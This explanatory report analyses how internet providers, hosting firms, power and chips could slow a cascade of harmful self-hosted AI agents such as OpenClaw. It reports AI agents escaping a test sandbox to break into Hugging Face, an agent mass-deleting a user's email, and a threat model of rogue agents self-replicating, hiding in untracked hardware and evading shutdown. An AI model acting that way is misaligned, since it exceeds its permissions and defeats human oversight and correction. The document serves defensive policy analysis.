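# Infrastructure leverage over self-hosted AI agents: networks, hosting, hardware, power and blockchains

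## What a self-hosted agent still depends on

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on a computer. It can read and write files, send messages, visit websites and run other programs. Many agents send each decision to a model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can refuse to answer. A self-hosted agent doesn't depend on such a company for its model, because its program and model both run on hardware that its operator owns or rents. This is possible because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Anyone can download, copy and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

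The lack of an off switch matters most if many such agents do harm together, as in a cascade, where each agent's harmful actions set off more of the same in others. But self-hosted agents still need other people to supply chips, electricity and, for almost anything they do in the outside world, an internet connection. Whether these suppliers could slow a cascade depends first on what the agents need and who provides it.

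### One action, from prompt to effect

OpenClaw is the best-known self-hosted agent program. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on the owner's computer and takes actions without waiting for a prompt. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* lists modest requirements for installing it: a Linux machine with 4 GB of memory and 20 GB of free storage, which an old laptop can offer. The agent also needs a model, which takes more computing power to run. The user either pastes in a key for a commercial model or, with a suitable graphics processor, downloads an open-weight model from an online library such as Hugging Face and runs it with Ollama, a free program for running models locally. Models that fit on home hardware are generally weaker than the best commercial ones.

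Suppose the owner of such a machine is away from home and uses the messaging app Telegram to ask the agent to find and pay the electrician's invoice. Telegram's servers pass the message to the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that runs continuously on the home machine. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the gateway then assembles the chat history, the permitted tools and the available "skills" (add-ons for particular services) and calls the model. If the model runs on the same machine through Ollama, the exchange between gateway and model stays on that machine. The model returns text that includes a command, such as one to search the inbox. OpenClaw runs the command, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

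The loop continues until a command has an outside effect, such as an email or a payment. *LivePI* (2026), a security test for agents, gave OpenClaw an email account and a wallet on the Solana blockchain from which it could transfer and swap tokens. OpenClaw can also run tasks on a schedule, so the loop can start without anyone typing anything.

Telegram, the mail service and any website the agent visits belong to the application layer, the services an agent uses directly. Their operators can block an account. Everything listed at the end of this section lies beneath that layer.

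### Three kinds of installation

People use "self-hosted" for several different arrangements, and TechRadar's guide uses it even when the model belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic. The differences between these arrangements determine who can stop the agent.

| Where the program runs | Where the model runs | Can an AI company cut it off? | Can a hosting company cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's machine | AI company's computers | Yes | No |
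| Rented server | The same rented server | No | Yes |
| Owner's machine | The same machine | No | No |

An agent that runs at home but calls a commercial model is only partly self-hosted. If the AI company cancels the key, the program keeps running but can't choose its next action until the owner connects another model. Running an open-weight model on a rented server ends the dependence on the AI company but creates one on the hosting company. Many users have a good reason to rent, because OpenClaw can by default read and write any file on its machine. TechRadar therefore recommends a rented server to keep it away from personal data. The owner depends on neither company only if the program and the model both run at home.

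*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, makes a similar distinction between cloud providers, which can disable a machine, revoke its credentials or block its traffic, and homes, where these controls often do not exist. SentinelLABS groups small rented servers with homes because outside security teams often have no contract with anyone involved and no legal authority over them. The small hosting company can still switch off its own machine.

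In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exploited flaws in the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's networks, without any human's knowledge or approval. As the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out, their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. Because one company owned those machines, an employee could have cut the power as a last resort. An AI company may lose that option when the model runs outside its premises.

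A home agent can also be unplugged, but only its owner is close enough to do it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, watched OpenClaw delete her email in bulk and could not stop it from her phone. Krebs on Security quotes her account of running to the computer. Unplugging ten thousand home agents would require ten thousand owners to act, and some would be asleep or unwilling. A few might not know that they had an agent. Krebs on Security also reports that an attack on the coding assistant Cline put OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

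### How many there are, and where they run

Nobody has a count of self-hosted agents. The closest evidence comes from internet scans, in which researchers contact a very large number of addresses and record which ones respond as a particular program would. They usually try one port, the numbered connection point on which that program listens.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most careful scan of Ollama in *Ollama in the Wild*. They probed all of IPv4, the older and still common system of internet addresses, every day from February 2025 to February 2026. Over the year 152,137 addresses answered, but only 16,059 answered on the last day, and the daily average was 13,254. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. SentinelLABS, working with the scanning company Censys, found a cumulative total of 175,108 hosts over 293 days. About 23,000 of these formed a persistent core that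 produced most of the activity.

The two studies disagree about which kinds of network the hosts are on. Xu and colleagues looked up the names that network operators attach to addresses, and found one for 43% of them. Of those named addresses, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and about 22% to home connections and other telecom lines. SentinelLABS sorted hosts by type of network and put 56% on fixed-access telecom networks, the category that includes home internet providers. A different grouping of the same data put 32% on telecom and residential networks, level with the largest cloud companies.

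Part of the gap probably comes from how addresses are classified and counted. Telecom companies also house servers, so sorting by network can overstate the share of homes. A home line whose address changes every few days can also enter a cumulative count many times. The study by Xu and colleagues may understate the share of homes, because more than half of its addresses had no name to classify. Their data show that long-lived hosts are rarely on lines recognisable as residential. Such lines made up 8.5% of the addresses seen on a single day and 1.1% of those seen on more than 180 days. These figures do not distinguish machines that were switched off from machines whose addresses changed.

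An Ollama server is not an agent by itself. The model Xu and colleagues found most often was smollm2:135m, a 271 MB file that is very small by current standards and poorly suited to planning an agent's work. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to request actions from other software, but this does not show that an agent program was connected and using it.

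Scans for OpenClaw count agent programs directly, and their results vary widely:

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 instances on 31 January 2026 by the title of the program's control page, up from about 1,000 less than a week before.
- The security company SecurityScorecard counted more than 40,000 in early February, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and soon afterwards more than 135,000, a figure reported by Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.
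- A search of Censys data on 31 March gave 63,070, as reported in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).
- *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a claim of more than 500,000 from late March.

CyberDesserts reads the March figure as a fall of roughly half since February, after repeated security warnings. But the March search covered only OpenClaw's usual port and three neighbouring ports. In early February, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the threat-hunting company Hunt.io, found only 47% of some 17,500 instances on the usual port, with most of the rest on the standard web ports. If that proportion still held in March, the true total would have been about 133,000, and there may have been no fall. The claim of 500,000 is nearly four times even that adjusted figure, so it is safer to set it aside.

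The OpenClaw scans agree better on where instances run. Hunt.io sampled 2,500 addresses and found 98.6% on cloud or hosting networks and only 20 on the networks of internet providers. About half of the March instances ran on three Chinese clouds, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Hunt.io also reports that exposed instances store keys for commercial models such as Claude, though it does not say what share of them do. Many of the visible OpenClaw agents may therefore depend on two companies, the one that hosts the program and the one that runs the model.

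Internet scans are most likely to miss agents running at home. Censys explains that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from its own machine, and OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for reaching it from elsewhere. Xu and colleagues note that their method misses machines behind firewalls, password-protected relays, or routers that share one public address among several devices, as well as machines on other ports or on IPv6, the newer address system. An agent can work without accepting any outside connections because it can open all the connections itself. In the *LivePI* test, the rented server's firewall blocked incoming traffic by default and allowed outgoing traffic, so a scanner could easily have missed the server, while the agent could still send mail and move tokens.

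So scans support an estimate of at least some tens of thousands of visible installations, and most of the OpenClaw ones are on rented servers. Scans cannot show how many agents run with a local model at home, and neither can registrations. Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week of its launch, but Krebs on Security puts the number of messages they posted at just over 100,000, so most accounts had probably posted nothing. The growth in visible AI tools is clearer than the total number of agents. Censys (2026), in a preview of its yearly report, found more than 294,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. That count includes relays to commercial models, tools for building AI applications, and programs that run models locally.

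### The dependencies that remain

Take away the AI company, and seven things remain on which a self-hosted agent may rely.

- Internet access: an internet provider, usually a telephone, cable or mobile company, carries data between the customer's line and the rest of the internet.
- Domain names: the domain name system turns a readable name such as example.org into the numeric address that computers use; organisations called registries keep the list for each ending, such as .org, and companies called registrars sell the names.
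- Hosting: a hosting company keeps servers in data centres, connects them to the internet and rents them out, whole or in slices.
- Chips: processors carry out the model's calculations; a small number of companies design and manufacture the most suitable ones, and the agent's operator or hosting company owns them after the sale.
- System software: the operating system and its drivers let programs use the hardware; Microsoft, Apple and the companies and volunteers behind Linux write and update them.
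- Electricity: power stations generate it, and grid operators and local utilities deliver it to the home or data centre.
- Validators: these are computers that help decide which transactions enter a blockchain, the shared record behind a cryptocurrency, and in what order; companies and individuals in many countries run them, usually for a fee or reward.

Every agent needs chips, system software and electricity whenever it runs. Hyperdimensional calls the cost of computation the only limit on copying agents that is intrinsic to AI. That is one commentator's judgement, but it is based on the fact that each extra running copy uses processor time and power that somebody has to pay for.

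Without internet access, an agent running on a local model can still produce text and delete every file on its own disk. It needs a connection to send an email, trade or reach an agent in another house.

Whether an agent needs the other three (domain names, hosting and validators) depends on how it is used. An agent that only opens connections doesn't need its own domain name. It still looks up other people's names when it contacts a website or mail server, unless it already has the numeric address. It needs its own hosting only if it runs on a rented server; at home, it just uses services that other people host. An agent that moves cryptocurrency depends on validators, but one that sorts mail or writes software can do without them.

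## When a dependency gives someone the power to slow a cascade

A dependency provides leverage over self-hosted agents only when an identifiable party can use it to interrupt or slow them. Every agent needs electricity, but that doesn't give the power company a practical way to stop one that misbehaves. The company may not know which homes have an agent, and cutting off a whole district would leave everyone else without power too. Even when a party has leverage, it may not be able to act in time, and whether it should act is a separate question.

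### The argument in five premises

The case for acting through infrastructure rests on five premises:

1. The agents need the resource.
2. A few identifiable parties control it.
3. Those parties can tell the agents from other users.
4. They can act before the cascade has run its course.
5. Acting does less harm than it prevents.

All five conditions must hold for the same resource at the same time. The first two are the easiest to establish because they only require knowing who supplies what, but both can be true when any of the other three is false.

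Home internet access can fail on the third premise. In many countries a few companies connect most homes, so the first two premises hold. But the same line carries the household's own traffic, and no provider keeps a list of customers who run agents. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest tracing a rogue AI system through its internet address. They expect this to work if the system has reached only a few data centres, but think that finding many copies on consumer hardware could be "effectively impossible". Investigators may not know at first who is behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the US president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need.

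Chip manufacturing fails the fourth condition because today's agents run on chips that their owners already have. Closing every factory would do nothing about a cascade that lasts one night. Barnett and colleagues count only dozens of highly advanced factories that make AI chips, and they propose a moratorium on new AI chips to delay dangerous systems, possibly by decades.

Electricity shows how the fifth can fail. If a grid operator could black out a city within minutes, doing so would stop every agent without a battery or generator, but it would also stop traffic lights, shops and home medical equipment. Only a very destructive cascade could justify that. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines even blunter measures, including a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics over a wide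 area. It considers them as responses to an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being or to the continuity of government.

### Four measures of a lever

Four measures make it possible to compare one lever with another.

- Coverage is the share of the agents in a cascade that the lever reaches. A hosting company can reach the agents on its own servers and no others.
- Selectivity is how well the lever can hit the agents concerned and spare everyone else. Suspending one customer's server is more selective than disconnecting the building.
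- Reaction time runs from the first sign of a cascade until the lever takes effect. It includes the time to notice the problem, to decide what to do and to carry it out; proposals for emergency orders are mainly attempts to shorten the deciding.
- Collateral cost is the harm that the interruption does to people and systems outside the cascade.

Less selective interventions usually cause more collateral harm, but not always. Suspending exactly the right server may do a great deal of harm if a clinic keeps its appointments on the same machine, while interrupting everybody for a few seconds may do very little.

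Coverage also affects whether a lever halts a cascade, so that it reaches no more agents, or only slows it. A slowed cascade may still reach every agent that remains connected, but later. The delay helps if somebody uses it, for example to warn owners, withdraw a faulty instruction or release a fix.

### Why a five-second pause worked in 2010

How a cascade moves determines what someone has to interrupt to slow it. In a spreading cascade, an instruction, a piece of code or a copy passes from agent to agent, so blocking their messages can slow it. In a reaction cascade, each agent responds to the effects of what the others do, such as falling prices, without exchanging anything with them. Blocking messages between these agents won't help while they all watch the same market.

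The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented reaction cascade among trading programs. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, describes a fall of more than 5% in share and futures prices within minutes and an equally rapid recovery. Much of the selling took place in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the transaction records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that a large automated selling program had rapidly sold E-mini contracts that day. It also found that the most active high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at great speed, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

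Stop orders can make such a fall self-reinforcing. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. The sale pushes the price lower, which may trigger the next stop order. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange, described the last moments of the fall to Congress (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). One stop order to sell 150 contracts took the price from 1,062 to 1,058.25 points. That triggered another order of the same size, which took it to 1,056. The price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second.

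At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, an automatic rule stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The rule applies when stop orders would move the price by more than six points. During the pause, traders could cancel or change their orders and enter new ones at a stated price. This gave sellers a chance to reconsider and buyers time to come forward. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had reached 1,097.

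The pause reached every order because, as Kirilenko and colleagues point out, the E-mini trades exclusively on Globex, CME's electronic system. It took about a second to trigger, since nobody had to approve it. The third premise hardly matters here, because a five-second wait does most traders little harm and the exchange therefore had no need to separate harmful orders from harmless ones.

How much of the recovery came from the pause is less certain. Duffy credits it with stabilising the market, but he was defending his own company's system. A timeline from SEC and CFTC (2010) gives some support, dating the start of the rebound to the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press report on the later official findings, adds that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased afterwards. Yet Duffy's testimony mentions renewed buying from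 several firms when the price reached 1,056, so part of the recovery might have come without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

Trading in individual shares did not pass through any single point, because many exchanges trade the same shares at once. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trade in a falling share, and it slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10 p.m., but other exchanges stayed open. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) puts Accenture's low for the day, one cent, at 2:47:54, 104 seconds later. CME Group blames the continued fall on orders that went to exchanges with fewer buyers. According to the regulators' preliminary report, some people thought the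 slowdown had made matters worse, while others thought it had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

In a reaction cascade, interrupting only some of the participants may therefore be worse than interrupting none, because it can shut out buyers who would have steadied the price while the sellers go elsewhere. In a spreading cascade, cutting off some of the agents at least stops those agents from spreading it further.

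Closing a crossing point for long is also disruptive. In November 2025 a technical fault stopped most trading at the exchange group CME for hours. According to ThinkAdvisor's *CME restarts most operations after hours long outage* (2025), the fault crippled key parts of the financial markets, and CME's Globex futures and options markets carry 90% of the group's volume.

Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safe mechanisms for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, in case AI systems set off cascading failures in them. Such mechanisms suit reaction cascades. A short pause does much less against a spreading cascade, because the affected agents resume where they left off. Stopping every agent for five seconds delays the spread by only five seconds unless someone repairs some of them in that time.

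### The test case

To put numbers on longer interruptions, suppose that a country has 30 million households and 100,000 self-hosted agents. Of these, 60,000 run in homes, one in every 500 households, and 40,000 run on rented servers. The agents exchange messages and add-ons. A faulty instruction starts in 100 agents and makes each one act harmfully and pass it on. At first, the number of affected agents doubles every 30 minutes. These numbers are assumptions for comparison, not a forecast.

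The doubling can't continue forever, because affected agents increasingly contact others that already have the instruction. Logistic growth is a standard way to describe this. It is easiest to follow through the ratio of affected to unaffected agents, which keeps doubling every 30 minutes even as the number of new cases levels off. The ratio begins at 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. Half of the agents are affected when it reaches 1 to 1, so it has to grow 999-fold. That takes just under ten doublings:

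T_half = log₂(999) × 0.5 hours ≈ 5.0 hours

The instruction has reached about 400 agents after one hour and about 6,000 after three. Most of the damage comes in the next two hours, when the number rises to 50,000.

Now suppose that at time t0 somebody pulls a lever with coverage c. The lever disconnects that share of the agents, whether or not they are affected, and keeps them disconnected. The ratio of affected to unaffected agents among the rest is the same as before. But only a share 1 − c of each agent's former contacts can still receive the instruction, so the cascade moves at 1 − c times its old speed. The time left until half of the reachable agents are affected grows from T_half − t0 to (T_half − t0)/(1 − c). The difference is the time gained:

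time gained = (T_half − t0) × c/(1 − c)

At hour 3, when about two hours remain, the formula gives these results:

| Coverage | Agents disconnected | New doubling time | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40,000 | 50 minutes | about 1.3 hours |
| 0.6 | 60,000 | 75 minutes | about 3 hours |
| 0.9 | 90,000 | 5 hours | about 18 hours |

A coverage of 0.4 corresponds to all the rented servers, and 0.6 to all the homes. The gain depends on the share of agents still connected, so it rises steeply towards the end of the range. Raising coverage from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts that share from 40% to 10%, which makes the remaining cascade four times slower.

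Speed can make up for low coverage. A lever that reaches 60% of the agents at hour 1 gains about 6 hours, while one that reaches 90% at hour 4.5 gains just over 4. At 60% coverage, each hour of delay reduces the time gained by an hour and a half. But to act at hour 1, someone must notice the problem when only 400 of 100,000 agents are affected, and be sure enough to disconnect 60,000.

If the number of affected agents doubles every 10 seconds instead, about as fast as the quickest computer worms have spread, half of the agents are affected in about 100 seconds. A lever with a coverage of 0.6 that takes effect after a minute gains roughly one more minute. A committee couldn't meet that quickly, so only an automatic rule set up in advance, like CME's, could act in time.

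The formula measures only time and leaves out two other effects. Agents disconnected before the instruction reaches them stay safe as long as they remain disconnected, so fewer agents are affected. But affected agents with a local model can still do damage on their own machines.

It also depends on three assumptions that would not hold for real agents. The first is even mixing, where every agent is equally likely to contact any other. If home agents mostly exchanged messages with other home agents, disconnecting every rented server would hardly slow the cascade in homes. If nearly all agents picked up the instruction from one shared library of add-ons, closing that library would slow the cascade far more than the formula predicts.

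The second assumption is that no agent recovers. In practice some owners would notice the damage and remove the instruction. With enough recovery, a lever that would otherwise only slow a cascade can halt it. Suppose an affected agent stays affected for an hour on average, and the cascade still doubles every 30 minutes at first. Each affected agent must then pass the instruction to about 2.4 others in that hour. A lever with a coverage of 0.6 would cut that number to just under one, and the cascade would shrink.

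The third is that neither agents nor owners adapt. A household that loses its broadband may connect through a mobile phone, and the owner of a suspended server may rent another. If half of the agents that were disconnected at hour 3 immediately reconnected by another route, coverage would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the gain from about 3 hours to about 50 minutes. An agent instructed to stay online might look for such a route itself.

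### The dispute over widely spread agents

The agents in the test case do harm by mistake and don't try to hide. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines a harder case, where AI agents copy themselves and operate outside human control. People still disagree about whether anyone could shut down such agents after they had spread widely.

In the pessimistic argument, agents could run on hardware that nobody tracks. Many graphics processors are already in private hands, and some companies rent out powerful ones with few identity checks. Agents with money could recruit people to buy more, or to set up front companies that buy them. If copies of the agents worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own security, finding one group would not expose the rest. Governments have often failed to eliminate insurgencies and hacker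 networks, even with great resources.

The main counterargument is that a self-hosted AI operation becomes easier to find as it grows. More copies make more contact with the outside world, and each contact is another chance of detection. Stopping agents from paying for computing power may also be easier than stopping the crimes that bring in the money. A model that takes up several terabytes would, by rough estimates, need around ten to twenty servers with eight data-centre processors each, joined by fast connections. A smaller model fits on a home machine but may not be skilled enough to evade investigators for long. Whether these dependencies can slow a cascade therefore depends partly on how capable small models become.

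The two positions are compatible. A person can believe that governments couldn't halt a cascade, because some rogue agents would survive a determined search, and also that governments could slow it by keeping the agents' numbers down.

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that is confined to data centres, but say it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible once the system has spread across personal computers. The methods they suggest for further research are electromagnetic pulse weapons, pervasive cyber weapons and cutting parts of the electricity grid.

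Their ratings of existing technology are consistent with this. They see no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting AI work at the data-centre level. They give the lowest rating to doing so on consumer computers, meaning that not even working prototypes exist. These ratings are the researchers' own preliminary estimates, not test results, and they support the paper's wider argument that governments should build the means of control before an emergency. Still, the difference is plausible, because homes have no operator who can disconnect a machine.

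Their doubt matters less for the test case than it would for agents in hiding. Most owners would want the faulty instruction gone and might help to remove it, and a useful delay doesn't require reaching every machine. The 40,000 agents on rented servers are easier to reach, if the hosting companies can find them. Disconnecting all of them at hour 3 delays the cascade by about 1.3 hours. A longer delay at that point requires reaching some of the 60,000 agents in homes.

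## Internet service providers and routing

The 60,000 home agents in the test case all connect to the internet through a provider. The provider knows which customer is using which address and can cut off a customer without visiting the house. Identifying which customers to cut off is harder, because a provider sees little of what a household does online.

### What a provider can see and do

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and destination and a port number. The provider needs the destination address to deliver the packet, and can also read the port and record when packets travel and how large they are. But most websites and messaging services encrypt the contents, so only the two ends can read them. The provider can often still learn a site's name from the customer's domain-name lookup or from the start of the connection, though newer protocols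 can hide the name too.

An agent uses the same kinds of encrypted connections as a browser or a phone app. If OpenClaw receives a request through Telegram and then searches a mailbox, the internet provider sees a household using Telegram and email. Running the model at home removes a possible clue, because the agent sends no requests to an AI company. Steady activity through the night might suggest an agent, but backups and security cameras produce that too.

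Agents are also rare, so even a good detector would mostly flag households without one. Suppose a provider could recognise 99% of the households with an agent from their traffic, and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. In the test case it would flag 59,400 households with an agent and about 299,400 without one, so five out of six flagged households would have no agent.

Providers have several ways to interfere with traffic, and each requires different knowledge:

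| Measure | What the provider must know | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | The address of a server that the agents use | Users of anything else at that address |
| Block a port | A port that the harmful traffic uses | Users of other programs on that port |
| Filter by content | A recognisable pattern in readable data | Few people, if the pattern is precise |
| Limit new connections | Nothing about the agents | Customers who contact many computers quickly |
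| Isolate a customer | Which customer has the agent | The rest of the household |
| Withdraw routes | Nothing about the agents | Everyone who uses those addresses |

The last measure applies to whole networks. The internet consists of autonomous systems, networks that each have one operator and announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can deliver traffic to. If an operator withdraws these announcements, other networks no longer have a route to its addresses.

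Customers can bypass some of these measures by relaying traffic through another network or switching to a second connection, such as a mobile phone. The measures therefore work best when the people affected have no reason to resist them.

### How soon filtering has to start

The Slammer worm spread too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many owners had not installed it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds.

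*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a second paper by the same team, explains why the worm spread so fast. The whole worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, and an infected computer could send copies to random addresses without waiting for replies. After about three minutes, the copies were probing a total of more than 55 million addresses a second, and the resulting congestion slowed further growth. Slammer infected over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, and the true number was probably higher. The worm's traffic disrupted flights, cash machines and an emergency call centre, although the worm contained no destructive instructions.

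Within an hour, many networks were blocking the port that the Slammer worm used. Slammer was an ideal target for this kind of filtering because it was easy to recognise and few other programs needed that port. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, since Slammer had already infected almost every vulnerable computer. Moore and colleagues add that if the worm had used the web's port, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. Agents do much of their work through web connections, so blocking ports is a poor way to stop them.

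The test case leaves more time, with a doubling every 30 minutes. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, examined how quickly defenders must react to a worm of roughly that speed. They simulated Code-Red, which had infected almost 360,000 computers in July 2001. In the simulation each infected computer tries ten random addresses a second, out of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. It therefore finds vulnerable computers at this rate:

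β = 10 × 360,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.00084 per second

At that rate, each infected computer infects another about every 20 minutes, so the number of infected computers doubles about every 14 minutes at first. The real Code-Red took 37 minutes to double, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, so defenders in the simulation probably have less time to respond than defenders had in 2001.

The simulation compared two defences: address blocking, which drops all traffic from computers known to be infected, and content filtering, which drops any packet containing a known piece of the worm. The researchers called a defence completely effective if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of vulnerable computers were infected after 24 hours. They began with the best case, in which all networks take part and are notified of each infection at the same time.

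Address blocking then succeeded only if it began within 20 minutes of each infection, which is the average time an infected computer takes to infect another. If defenders block each infected computer sooner than that, it passes the worm to fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering could take up to two hours, because a single description of the worm is enough to block every copy. Against a worm ten times as fast, keeping infection to 10% required address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18.

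Content filtering is the least effective defence against agents. A provider can't search encrypted packets for a pattern, and even readable traffic may have no fixed pattern, since an agent can word the same instruction differently each time. *Internet Quarantine* describes a similar problem with worms that change their own code. If every copy looks different, content filtering becomes equivalent to address blocking and has the same shorter deadline.

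The researchers then tested content filtering by only some networks, with a two-hour reaction time. When the customer networks in 75% of autonomous systems took part, the worm still infected over a quarter of vulnerable computers. Filtering by the 20 largest internet providers limited infection to a minority of them, and filtering by the 40 largest kept it below 5%. Large providers are more effective because they also carry traffic between other networks. The ten largest covered 88% of the paths between vulnerable computers.

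The few uncovered paths still matter if a worm is fast. In the simulation, even the 100 largest networks could not stop a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red from infecting at least 18% of vulnerable computers, however quickly they reacted. The simulation used a map of the internet from July 2001, when it had 11,582 autonomous systems. Vermeer estimates that there are now about 200,000 and notes that large content companies often use private links. The simulation still shows why a few large networks can do more than thousands of small ones, but the exact numbers may no longer hold.

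Automatic defences can act without waiting for human decisions. In *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004) designed methods for network hardware that could stop a scanning computer after fewer than ten scans, with very few false alarms. A gentler method, which *Internet Quarantine* credits to Matthew Williamson, limits how often each computer may contact new addresses. If every computer had this limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, with little inconvenience to most users.

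Both methods depend on worms making new contacts far more often than people do, but agents needn't do this. In the test case, each affected agent initially passes the instruction to about 1.4 others an hour, and these may be agents it already exchanges messages with. Even a limit of one new contact a minute would hardly slow the spread. To act against such an agent, a provider probably needs someone to tell it which household the agent is in.

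### Isolating one household at a time

Providers already isolate customers whose devices carry malware. Researchers have measured the results for Mirai, malware that takes over poorly protected household devices such as cameras. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that more than 87% of infected devices were on home broadband networks. They then worked with a European provider that has several million customers.

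The provider moves an infected customer's connection into a "walled garden", a restricted network that allows access to only 41 approved domains. These include sites for clean-up tools, Microsoft updates, online banking, webmail and a forum for elderly people. Customers who try to visit any other website see a page that explains the infection and how to remove it. They can leave by submitting a form describing what they have done, but the provider withdraws this option after two quarantines within 30 days. They can also ask staff for help, and the restriction ends automatically after 30 days.

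From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. They compared them with 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier that year with less clear instructions.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
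| Quarantine, standard instructions | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine helped more than no notice, a statistically significant difference, although the groups were small. The email made no measurable difference. There was also no strong evidence that clearer instructions helped, so losing the connection probably mattered more than the wording. Only 5% of the 97 customers in the earlier group were infected again in the next five months.

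One likely reason so many infections cleared without any notice is that Mirai disappears when a device restarts. About 37% of the infections in the no-notice group vanished from the monitoring data within an hour. On the provider's business network, where customers may restart devices less often, only 58% were clean after 14 days. An instruction saved in an agent's files would survive a restart, so fewer agents might recover on their own.

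The time until quarantine begins matters more for slowing a cascade than the 26 hours, because a quarantined agent can no longer reach most others even before anyone has cleaned it. But this provider relied on daily reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit that monitors infected computers, and these included only around 10% of the infected addresses that the researchers could see by watching unused parts of the internet. Mirai's traffic was also unusually easy for the researchers to recognize, because every packet it used to search for victims repeated the destination address in another field. A faulty instruction inside an encrypted message has no comparable sign, so a report would have to come from someone else, such as a messaging service or a person whom the agent had harmed.

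The walled garden also had room for only a small number of customers, and the provider sent only an email when it was full, which sometimes happened. Çetin, Altena and colleagues counted 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers at a medium-sized provider between April and October 2017, or about eight a day. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* suggests that the method is unlikely to spread easily, because providers have little incentive to pay for it. The list of approved sites would also need to change, because an agent with access to webmail could keep sending harmful messages from inside the quarantine.

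### Blocking addresses at half an hour's notice

Italy makes its providers act much faster than this. Under a July 2023 law, they must block an internet address or domain name within 30 minutes of a report that it carries illegal streams, mainly of football matches. Copyright holders submit the reports through a platform called Piracy Shield. Neither the providers nor AGCOM, the communications regulator, checks a report before the block takes effect.

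Blocking an IP address is risky because many websites can share it. On 1 February 2024, less than a month after the platform began operating, it blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers many customers' websites from shared servers. More than 40,000 sites became unreachable from Italy, according to *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025). Blocking a domain name can also cause outages. On the evening of 19 October 2024, a copyright holder reported a domain name that Google Drive and YouTube needed, and both services failed in Italy for several hours. Some effects lasted into the next day because computers had stored the altered result of the domain name lookup.

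AGCOM doesn't publish its list of blocks, so the researchers used a leaked copy and checked it against two official and commercial lookup services. By 4 June 2025 the platform had blocked 10,918 addresses, and 98.6% of them were still blocked. The platform launched without a procedure for lifting blocks. The government added one in October 2024, but an owner who can't see the list may not know that their address is blocked.

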